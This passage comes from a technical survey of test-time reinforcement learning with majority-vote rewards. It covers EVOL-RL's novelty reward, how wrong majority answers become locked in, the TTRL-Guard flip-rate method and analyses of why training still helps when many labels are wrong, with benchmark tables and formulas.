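Gold rewards can produce the same trade-off. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to four, average accuracy in mathematics rose slightly, from 44.1% to 45.0%, while pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%. Both pass@64 figures were still above the untrained model's 68.4%. On IF-Eval, an instruction-following test unrelated to the training problems, the standard run raised single-response accuracy from 22.7% to 30.2% but lowered pass@64 from 80.5% to 72.9%.

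The narrowing appears milder on factual questions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning greatly improved models' recall of facts with up to 64 samples, but that their lead over the original models shrank as the number of samples approached 256. Training had mostly made it easier to sample facts that the original models already produced rarely.

### EVOL-RL: rewarding different reasoning

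Some methods reward variety directly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoVo, which adds a curiosity bonus for reasoning steps to which the model assigned low probability. CoVo's main reward depends on comparing different answers, which becomes difficult if the samples grow alike.

Zhou and colleagues developed EVOL-RL, which keeps TTRL's sampling and voting but also rewards samples whose reasoning differs from the rest. A separate model converts the reasoning in each sample into a vector, and the cosine similarity between two vectors measures how alike the reasoning is. The novelty of sample i is

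u_i = 1 − (0.5 · s_i + 0.5 · m_i)

Here s_i is its average similarity to the other samples on the same side of the vote, and m_i is its similarity to the most similar sample on either side. EVOL-RL then rescales novelty separately for majority and minority samples, so that the least novel sample on each side gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. With this rescaled value n_i, the rewards are:

| Sample | Reward | Range |
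|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority answer | 0.5 + 0.5 · n_i | 0.5 to 1 |
| Gives another answer | −1 + 0.5 · n_i | −1 to −0.5 |
| Has no readable numerical answer | −1 | −1 |

If three majority samples have novelty scores of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, their rewards are 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Every majority sample still gets a higher reward than any minority sample, no matter how novel the minority sample is.

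With this design, a unanimous vote no longer stops learning. The rewards still range from 0.5 to 1, so the model keeps moving away from its most common line of reasoning.

The design penalises several samples that reach the same minority answer in similar ways more than an isolated guess, because their novelty is low. Zhou and colleagues intended this to guard against common mistakes, but it applies equally to a correct answer that narrowly lost the vote.

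EVOL-RL supports the novelty reward with two further changes. The first is a small bonus for token entropy, which discourages overly certain predictions. The second lets a token's probability rise by 28%, instead of the usual 20%, before the limit on updates takes effect, which helps rare tokens become more likely. In Jin and colleagues' experiments with gold rewards, the second change alone kept entropy at 0.54, compared with 0.02 under the usual limit.

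Zhou and colleagues also proved that, for a simplified version of the objective, adding a small enough bonus for variety makes the best model use every correct method while still giving no probability to wrong answers. Without the bonus, the reward depends only on correctness, so a model that always uses one correct method scores as well as one that uses several. The proof assumes that the reward identifies correct answers, so it doesn't cover cases where the majority is wrong.

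### What EVOL-RL improved

EVOL-RL's pass@1 was an average of 5.3 points higher than TTRL's over the 30 comparisons, and its pass@16 was 11.8 points higher. Its pass@16 was also higher than the untrained model's in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The table gives results in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on MATH-500, including runs with parts of EVOL-RL removed.

| Method | pass@1, MATH-500 | pass@1, AIME 2024 | pass@1, AIME 2025 | pass@16, MATH-500 | pass@16, AIME 2024 | pass@16, AIME 2025 |
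|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 89.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 79.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 83.2 | 28.0 | 29.9 |
| ECHO | 78.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 31.7 |
| EVOL-RL | 79.8 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 93.8 | 43.2 | 41.9 |
| EVOL-RL without novelty reward | 79.3 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 88.7 | 27.0 | 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL without entropy bonus | 79.5 | 18.3 | 14.7 | 93.4 | 38.5 | 34.3 |
| EVOL-RL without wider limit | 75.1 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 91.8 | 31.8 | 31.3 |

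The novelty reward made the largest difference to pass@16 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but the wider limit mattered almost as much on the harder benchmarks. When the model was trained on AIME 2024, removing the novelty reward lowered scores much less, and removing the entropy bonus alone returned the model to roughly its untrained scores. The three parts interact, and which one matters most depends on the training questions.

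Rewarding novelty too strongly can reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tried doubling, tripling and quadrupling the effect of novelty on the reward. At four times the original strength, a sample with a minority answer could receive a higher reward than one with the majority answer, and pass@1 on MATH-500 fell to 36.4%, compared with 67.4% before training.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one sample was right on MATH-500 questions that the majority got wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this fraction fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL. Over the whole run (steps 0 to 180), it fell from 46.6% to 34.4% with TTRL but barely changed with EVOL-RL, from 50.1% to 50.9%. The two starting figures come from the same untrained model, so a difference of three or four points can arise by chance. The set of questions with wrong majorities also changes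 during training, and those that remain may be harder, but this applies to both methods, and only TTRL showed a clear decline.

The extra variety seems to include different mathematical methods as well as different wording. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model compare pairs of correct solutions to the same AIME 2024 problem. It judged that 11.1% of the pairs used different approaches before training with EVOL-RL and 22.2% after. The comparison covered only 25 pairs before training and 51 after, and it did not include TTRL. Rewording a solution also adds little novelty, since reworded solutions had an average similarity of 0.83 to their originals, compared with 0.68 for unrelated solutions to the same problem.

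Part of EVOL-RL's advantage may come from longer reasoning. At first, both methods shortened the model's responses and lowered its entropy. Under EVOL-RL, the average response then grew from 593 tokens at step 40 to 1,983 at step 105, and accuracy on AIME 2025 recovered. Under TTRL, the average response shrank from 524 to 488 tokens over the same period. Comparing the methods at equal response lengths would help separate the benefit of varied reasoning from that of longer reasoning.

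Zhou and colleagues also added the three changes to GRPO with true answers. Pass@16 rose by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 points on AIME 2025, and pass@1 rose by 8.5 and 7.1 points. The changes therefore also help when the labels are reliable and don't depend on the variety of the model's samples.

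## How a wrong majority answer becomes permanent

EVOL-RL keeps a model's reasoning varied, but like TTRL it favours every sample that agrees with the majority. If the most common answer to a question is wrong, training can strengthen it until nearly all samples give it and further training changes nothing, a state called lock-in. Lock-in starts with a wrong label, which a vote can produce in two ways.

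### Two sources of wrong labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues call the two errors population-majority bias (the model's most likely answer is wrong) and finite-rollout variation (the vote happens to elect a less likely answer). For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that the vote elects the less likely answer. The chance of a wrong label is then

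U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

U equals V when the most likely answer is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. A wrong label in the first case, or a right label in the second, occurs only by chance.

The table gives the chance that the right answer wins the vote.

| Samples in the vote | Right answer has probability 0.4 | Right answer has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
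| 15 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 63 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

More samples help in the last column and hurt in the middle one, where they make the wrong label almost certain. Suppose 70% of the training questions are like those in the last column and 30% are like those in the middle one. Voting over 7 samples then gives wrong labels to 42% of the questions, and voting over 63 gives wrong labels to 32%. No number of samples can bring that share below 30%.

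Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, using majority votes over 16, 32 and 64 samples. With more samples, the labels fluctuated less from step to step and accuracy improved more steadily, as expected if larger votes reduce the random variation from sampling a finite number of answers.

The vote-based weights described earlier contributed part of the gain from the training method PC-Dr.DPO. When the weights no longer depended on the vote, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500.

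Two other parts of the method could encourage lock-in. The first is the rule for picking the pseudo-label. The method measures how much the previous update raised or lowered the log-probability of each sample, adds up these changes for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. This gives an advantage to answers that training already favours. The rule did better than plain vote counting, which scored 44.6% on AMC and 71.4% on MATH-500.

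The second is a cache that stores the samples for a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote produces a different answer, the method ignores that vote and trains the model to reproduce the stored samples. This raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, presumably because most of the stored answers were right. But if the first unanimous answer is wrong, the method keeps training the model on it even when later votes produce the right answer.

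On AIME 2025, the two weakest models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, collapsed under both TTRL and PC-Dr.DPO. They had answered less than 1% of samples correctly before training, so a more careful treatment of sampling noise could do little to help.

### One question, vote by vote

For the question whose right answer starts with a probability of 0.4, we can model training as a series of majority votes, each over seven samples. Each vote multiplies the odds of the winning answer by 1.5, and the process ends when either answer's probability exceeds 0.95.

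| Right answer's current probability | Chance of winning the next vote | Chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The first vote matters most. If the right answer wins it, the two answers become equally likely. If the right answer loses, its chance of eventually prevailing drops from 16% to 2%. With 63 samples per vote, its chance from the same start would be 3% rather than 16%. Votes with fewer samples help whichever answer starts out behind, including a wrong answer on questions where the model starts out right.

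The right answer can always regain the majority in principle, but if each sample has a 0.05 probability of being right, it wins a vote of seven only about once in 5,000 votes. With a gold reward, training would reinforce any correct sample, and at least one of the seven would be correct 30% of the time. With a majority reward, training penalizes a correct sample when it disagrees with the majority.

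### Predicting the winner before training

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) worked out the odds of such races for multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single letter. The model gives each letter a score, called a logit, and a letter's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The gap between the logits of the two leading letters is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.41.

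The leading answer wins votes more often than the runner-up, which tends to widen the gap between them. Chance can widen or narrow the gap, and matters most at the start, when the gap is small and a few unusual votes can reverse it. Once one answer is clearly ahead, the tendency to widen outweighs chance, so the outcome is usually settled well before the votes become unanimous.

If each letter had its own separate logit to adjust, the chance that the runner-up wins would be approximately

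P = Φᶜ(g / (σ√η))

Here g is the starting gap, and η is the effective step size, which is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly a change in the parameters moves the gap. The constant σ measures the noise from the votes, and Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The formula gives 50% when the gap is zero, 16% when it equals σ√η, and 2.3% when it is twice that. It becomes exact as the steps become very small.

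With two answers and seven samples per vote, σ is about 0.49 if training subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. A runner-up that starts with probability 0.4 then wins about 5% of the time when the step size η is 0.25, and less than 1% of the time when η is 0.1. With smaller steps, the outcome depends on more votes, so luck averages out and the original leader nearly always wins, whether or not it is correct.

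In a real network, the letters share parameters, so an update that lowers one letter's logit also moves the others. Training steadily pushes down the letters that trail the two leaders. If D shares more with those letters than B does, D is dragged down with them, and B gains on it without winning any more votes. Hwang and colleagues add a shift b to the formula to account for this:

P = Φᶜ((g + b) / (σ√η))

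The value of σ also changes slightly. A positive b raises the leader's chance of winning, and a negative b raises the runner-up's. If g and σ√η are both 0.3, the runner-up wins 16% of the time without a shift and 50% with a shift of b = −0.3. Smaller steps reduce the noise but not the shift, so with very small steps the shared parameters can determine the winner almost by themselves.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. For the smaller Qwen model, the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so whether the model ended up right depended on which of the two letters it settled on. Most runs trained on a single question and stopped when one letter reached a probability of 0.95.

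Before training, Hwang and colleagues measured how the letters' logits were linked through the parameters and used these measurements to simulate each race. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the original leader won, 0 if it lost). Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The simulation's score was 0.057 to 0.084 better than that of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. The table compares the simulation with the two formulas on runs where no third letter was expected to overtake the leaders.

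| Model | Simulation | Formula with the shift | Formula without the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |

The formula with the shift predicts nearly as well as the simulation. Without the shift, it is little better than predicting 50% for every question on the smaller Qwen model, and worse than that on Llama. The simulation ranked the questions well, but its probabilities were somewhat too extreme for the two small models and too close to 50% for the larger one.

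Training on many questions at once made the original leader lose more often. In sets of 64 questions, it won on 68% of them, close to the predicted 67%, compared with 83% when the questions did not affect each other. Lock-in also lasted. In the sets trained for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached the 0.95 threshold, and no other letter later overtook the winner on any of them.

These results apply to single-letter answers that the model gives without reasoning first. The formula may not apply to mathematics problems, because the answer comes at the end of a long solution and many different solutions can lead to it. The experiments also left out the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability and the penalty for moving away from a reference model, both of which are common in reinforcement learning.

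### Single-problem runs with full solutions

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with full written solutions. They based the reward on entropy rather than voting. Each sample's reward was the average log-probability of its tokens, so training favoured the responses that were most predictable to the model. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight samples per pass.

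Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The outcome seemed to depend on the sample with the highest reward. On the two problems that improved, that sample was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong. On the one that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong.

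In the four single-problem voting runs described earlier, each vote used 1,024 samples, so chance could hardly affect the result, and the majority answer never changed. Smaller votes let the right answer win occasionally, but that may not be enough to correct the model. In another experiment, He and colleagues used a majority reward on 32 problems where a wrong answer had won an earlier vote with over 40% of 64 samples. The votes during training used only eight samples. At a few early steps, the right answer won one or two of these votes, but after 100 steps it won none, even though the model's accuracy on other problems improved.

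The same kind of amplification can affect a model's behaviour as well as its answers. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues found that majority-reward training could make a relatively safe model safer and a vulnerable one more harmful. Reasoning ability declined in both cases.

### Right answers lost during TTRL

Ordinary TTRL runs train on many problems together, and a rising average can hide problems on which the model gets worse. To find such problems, Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked each one through training (*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. The overall figures below cover AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

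For each problem, they averaged the fraction of correct samples over the first three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and again over the last five. They call this fraction label accuracy, although other work on this subject usually uses that term for the accuracy of the majority answers.

| Category | Fraction right at the start | Fraction right at the end | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
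| Right throughout | at least 0.7 | at least 0.6 | 44.5% |
| Learned | below 0.15 | at least 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Degraded | at least 0.5 | more than 0.2 lower than at the start | 21.6% |

The remaining third is mostly problems that the model got wrong throughout. Degraded problems outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1. Lin and colleagues describe degraded problems as corrupted from correct to incorrect, but their definition also includes a problem that falls from 0.8 to 0.55, even though the right answer still wins the vote. Most declines were probably larger than that, since on MATH-500 degraded problems fell by an average of 0.63 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B.

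Under TTRL, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, yet only 0.4% of the problems count as learned. The test for a learned problem is much stricter than a rise in accuracy, and the starting figure it uses already includes any improvement before the third checkpoint. Much of the accuracy gain must therefore have come early in training or on problems that the model already solved some of the time.

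The damage was also very uneven across models. The table gives the percentages for MATH-500.

| Model | Right throughout | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8 | 53.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If each problem is counted once per model, nearly four fifths of the degraded problems behind the 21.6% figure come from Llama's results on MATH-500. Lin and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest when a model is moderately good at a benchmark, because it has correct answers to lose and its wrong answers are plausible enough to win the vote. Llama had almost no correct answers to lose on AIME 2025.

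The Llama figures and the same paper's accuracy results can't describe the same model at the same point in training. The share of correct samples on degraded problems fell by 0.63 on average, so it can have averaged at most 37% at the end. Problems that were always wrong started below 15% and did not improve on average. Even if every other problem ended at 100%, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 would be about 35%, but the paper reports 52.1% after TTRL.

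Wang, Wang and colleagues also tracked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, apparently with their own method, and found much less damage. By the end of training, the model solved about 90% of the problems that its first majority vote had solved, along with some new ones. There is good evidence that TTRL can replace right answers with wrong ones, but the claim that this happened on more than half of these problems needs a second measurement.

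### The flip rate as a warning sign

Lin and colleagues found that, among the MATH-500 problems Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. They call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the extinction window. Problems that entered the degraded category rarely recovered.

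To find this period without an answer key, they measured the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer had changed since the previous step. It typically rose early in training and then fell as the votes settled. Accuracy declined visibly only after the flip rate had fallen. For Llama on MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it had dropped.

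A falling flip rate fits Hwang and colleagues' account of an early competition between answers, and developers can use it as a warning before accuracy falls. However, the flip rate also falls when votes settle on the right answer. It can show that the competition is ending, but developers need other evidence to tell whether the right answer won.

### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to intervene while the race is still open. It computes a separate flip rate for each problem, F, which is the fraction of the last five votes in which the majority answer changed. It then makes three changes to TTRL:

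1. **Smaller updates.** It multiplies a problem's loss by 1 − F/2, so a problem whose winner changed in two of the last five votes counts for 80%. It reduces the weight further if an answer has a large vote share despite frequent changes, or if one answer has dominated from the beginning.
2. **Rewards for strong minorities.** While F is above 0.3, other answers with at least eight of 32 samples also receive a small reward.
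3. **Skipped updates.** If a problem's F was once above 0.3 and its average vote share over the last five votes is above one half, the method skips the problem 70% of the time. It skips at most a quarter of the problems at each step.

The first change slows the race between competing answers. Because the weight applies to the whole loss rather than only to the rewards, GRPO doesn't cancel it. The paper's abstract describes the weight as falling when the flip rate declines, but the formula gives the lowest weights when the flip rate is highest.

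In the bicycle problem, where 40 won the vote, the second change would help the right answer, 25, because it had 30% of the samples. It would help a wrong runner-up just as much. The third change limits further damage after a wrong answer has taken over, but it also slows learning when the right answer has won a close vote.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

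| Model | No training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

With all three models, TTRL-Guard also had a higher average than CoVerRL, which has the model check its majority answers. TTRL-Guard's most prominent result is a 54% relative improvement for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%, or between two and three more problems out of 30. On MATH-500, the same model improved by only one point, from 81.0% to 82.0%.

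The method prevented losses more than it helped the model solve new problems. For Llama on MATH-500, the share of degraded problems fell from 53.8% to 24.0%, while the share of learned problems rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, or from one problem to four. The larger drop given in the paper, from 60.2% to 28.0%, also includes milder declines. These figures come from the same measurements that conflict with Llama's reported accuracy, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

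For Qwen3-4B, rewarding strong minorities alone gave an average of 59.5%, almost as much as all three changes together. TTRL-Guard's advantage appeared after the extinction window had closed, and Lin and colleagues take this timing as causal evidence that controlling the flip rate caused the gains. But the changes also reduce the size and number of updates, which could delay damage whether or not the flip rate matters. A run with equally large reductions on randomly chosen problems would help separate the two explanations.

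TTRL-Guard added 3.8% to the training time per step for Llama and cut it by 29.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, where skipping updates saved more work. It is most useful when the model initially gets between 30% and 70% of its samples right. Its settings may need tuning for each dataset. In a test of the first change on Qwen2.5-7B and MATH-500, moving the flip-rate threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 changed accuracy by up to 2.5 points, more than the full method gained over TTRL there. Without an answer key, a developer would struggle to tell which threshold was best.

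## Why training can succeed although many labels are wrong

Test-time reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate than its original majority votes, which could not happen if training only taught the model to repeat the answer that won the vote on each question. Zuo and colleagues found that after training on AMC, single responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate than majority votes over 16 samples from the original model. On MATH-500, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.4% right with majority votes over 64 samples, while the trained model got 83.4% right with single responses.

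These comparisons may overstate what the model learned. Untrained models often ramble until they reach the length limit, and a vote can't count a sample that ends without an answer. The gap is also small on AIME 2024, where 37% of the first majority labels were right and the trained 7-billion-parameter model reached 40.2%. The model would have scored almost as well if it had only learned its first labels. That would not explain the larger gaps on AMC and MATH-500.

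### The "lucky hit" argument

Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong label still produces mostly correct rewards. A sample that disagrees with the majority label gets a reward of zero, and zero is correct if the sample is also wrong. They call this a "lucky hit".

At the start of training on AIME 2024, label accuracy was 37%, but reward accuracy, the fraction of samples that get the same reward from the pseudo-label as from the true answer, was 92%. Every reward is correct when the label is right, and a wrong label gives the wrong reward only to samples that match it and samples that give the true answer. The figures imply that these two groups made up about 13% of the samples on mislabelled questions. Their share was this small because the model's wrong answers were scattered.

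Reward accuracy stayed above 75% during training, although label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%. Reward accuracy tends to fall as the samples converge on wrong labels, because more of them are then rewarded for a wrong answer. If all samples for a question give the same wrong answer, every reward is incorrect.

Zuo and colleagues note that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes. This is a reason to distrust reward accuracy as a measure. The original model got 12.9% of its AIME 2024 samples right, so giving every sample a reward of zero would have been about 87% accurate, but the model would have learned nothing.

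### A test with ten samples

Suppose three of ten samples share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. The table shows the rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Samples | Majority reward | Gold reward | Advantage, majority reward | Advantage, gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with the same wrong answer | 1 | 0 | +1.53 | −0.33 |
| One with the right answer | 0 | 1 | −0.65 | +3.00 |
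| Six with different wrong answers | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.33 |

Reward accuracy is 60%, but training rewards only wrong samples and penalizes the only right one. The right sample gets the same penalty as each of the six scattered errors, so correctly penalizing those errors does nothing to make the model prefer the right answer.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a more informative measure, J, which compares a checker with random guessing. J is the fraction of right samples that the checker rewards minus the fraction of wrong samples that it rewards. Here J is 0/1 − 3/9, or −0.33, which is worse than rewarding samples at random. Rewarding no samples gives a J of zero.

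Suppose we add a second question, on which four of ten samples are right and win the vote. Across both questions, four of the five right samples and three of the 15 wrong ones get a reward, so J is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The rewards favor right answers overall, but training helps with the first question only if what the model learns from the second carries over.

### How questions affect each other

Wilson and colleagues argue that this carry-over explains why wrong labels do so little harm. Each question in a batch has a gradient, the direction in which its samples and rewards push the model's parameters. Training sums these gradients into one update, which affects the model's answers to every question.

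In a test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a large batch, most of the change in a question's output therefore comes from the other questions' gradients. The table shows how much came from its own.

| Model | 8 questions per batch | 64 questions per batch |
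|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.8% | 0.38% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.4% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.7% | 0.83% |

Wilson and colleagues then looked at 76 questions with wrong majority answers in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. They calculated that the update from the whole batch would raise the chance of a right answer on 82% of them. This first-order estimate uses the gradients to predict the effect of a very small step.

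Nearly all of this benefit came from the other questions. Their contribution barely changed when Wilson and colleagues replaced the majority answers with true answers for the whole batch.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

A wrong label can still do harm if it pushes the model in the same direction as many other wrong labels. To separate harmful errors from harmless ones, Wilson and colleagues write the update from majority rewards as

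G_maj = (1 − s) · G_gold + E

Here G_gold is the update that true answers would have produced from the same samples. The shrinkage, s, is the fraction of G_gold that is missing from the majority update. E is the part of the majority update at right angles to G_gold, and the misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold. Shrinkage acts much like a smaller learning rate, whereas E changes what the model learns.

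Unrelated errors mostly cancel. A hundred errors of length 1 in unrelated directions add up to a length of about 10, while a hundred in the same direction add up to 100. For a batch of B questions, a fraction ε of which have wrong labels, the misdirection is given by

R² = ε · q² · [1 + (εB − 1) · c_E] / [1 + (B − 1) · c_G]

The ratio q compares the typical size of one question's error with that of one question's gold gradient. The coherence c_E measures how much the errors on different questions point in the same direction, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. c_G measures the same thing for the gold gradients.

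The table gives R when half the labels are wrong, q is 1 and c_G is 0.02.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (c_E = 0) | Errors as coherent as the gold gradients (c_E = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2,048 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

If the errors are unrelated, a large enough batch can make the misdirection as small as desired, even though half the labels are wrong. But coherent errors keep R at or above ε · q · √(c_E/c_G), which is 0.5 in this example, regardless of batch size.

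For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients had an average pairwise cosine of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 on questions where it was wrong. (A cosine of 1 means two gradients have the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.) The errors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.0004 or less, about what a random reward produced.

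### Comparing updates on five models

Even two gold updates differ considerably if they come from different questions, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and compared the majority update from one half with the gold update from the other. As a benchmark, they compared the gold updates from the two halves with each other. The last column gives the estimated cosine between the majority and gold updates for an unlimited number of questions.

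| Model | Gold and gold | Majority and gold | Estimate for unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

All five confidence intervals for the cosine include 1, so on average the majority reward pushed these models in the same direction as true answers would have. An estimate can exceed 1, although a true cosine can't. For a single question, the cosine averaged only 0.5 to 0.6, so the agreement depends on adding up many questions.

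The comparison leaves out questions on which all samples were right or all were wrong, because these have no gold gradient. This excluded 92 of the 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. When Wilson and colleagues put them back, the estimated cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The excluded questions include some of the most worrying cases, because the majority reward still pushes the model towards a wrong answer on questions it always gets wrong.

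### Random errors and systematic errors

Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the gold rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either by flipping individual rewards at random or by flipping the same fraction but choosing the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between each corrupted update and the uncorrupted one.

| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
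|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips weaken the update without changing its average direction. If each reward has a 30% chance of being flipped, right samples get an average reward of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.3. The difference is 0.4 instead of 1, so the expected update is 40% of its original size. The estimate of 1.04 is noisy, and Wilson and colleagues gave no confidence interval for it. Flipping by length rewards short responses on every question, and at a 30% flip rate the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction.

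This is a more serious problem for the lucky-hit argument than the ten-sample example is. Rewards that are 90% accurate can leave the direction of training intact or distort it badly, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern.

The majority reward was wrong for 7.5% of these samples and had a cosine of 0.997. A reward based on one randomly chosen sample's answer was wrong more often, for 18.9% of samples, and had a lower cosine of 0.961. Wilson and colleagues say its cosine is lower because it favors frequent answers on every question. The majority reward differs from the gold reward only where the majority is wrong.

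### From single updates to whole training runs

Wilson and colleagues tested whether this agreement lasts by training Qwen3-4B-Base on a set of 29,000 mathematics problems, once with majority rewards and once with gold rewards. Both runs used the same 256 questions at each step. After 20 steps, the majority update still delivered 98% of the gold update and pointed only 14 degrees away from it.

Training with majority rewards also corrected answers to questions outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), while three of the 68 majorities that had been right became wrong. Resampling without further training corrected only 7% of the wrong majorities.

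The increase in readable answers could explain some of these corrections, but probably not most. In the first eight steps of the gold run, the fraction of samples with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84%, but the accuracy of the majority answers on the training questions rose only from 34.4% to 34.8%.

However, similar updates did not produce equally good models. On all of MATH-500, the majority run gained 23.7 points in single-response accuracy, 90% of the gold run's gain. Majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards, so the majority run made only about a quarter of the gold run's gain. Doubling the majority run's batch to 512 questions did not clearly narrow the gap at step 10, although repeated runs also differed widely at that step.

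Small errors that persist from step to step may contribute. The errors at different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold gradients. The errors therefore built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. The two runs lasted only 26 steps, so longer runs might still fail. Both runs used the same model from the Qwen family, whose models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

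In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar change over time when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with half the labels wrong. At first, its majority answers improved about equally on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, but later the mislabelled questions fell behind.

They also attribute the early improvement to shared parameters, and they proved that right answers gain on wrong labels if the fraction of wrong labels is below

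γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here γ measures how much learning from a correctly labelled question helps with a mislabelled one, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on the two kinds of question. If G_c and G_n are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. But the proof assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, which usually isn't true when the wrong label won a majority vote.

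*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports stronger evidence of harm. Training with 50% wrong labels gave clearly worse results than training with correct ones, and accuracy on AIME showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. None of the five improved training algorithms that the paper tested helped. These results are compatible with the early agreement that Wilson and colleagues measured, but they contradict any claim that label errors hardly matter over a long run.

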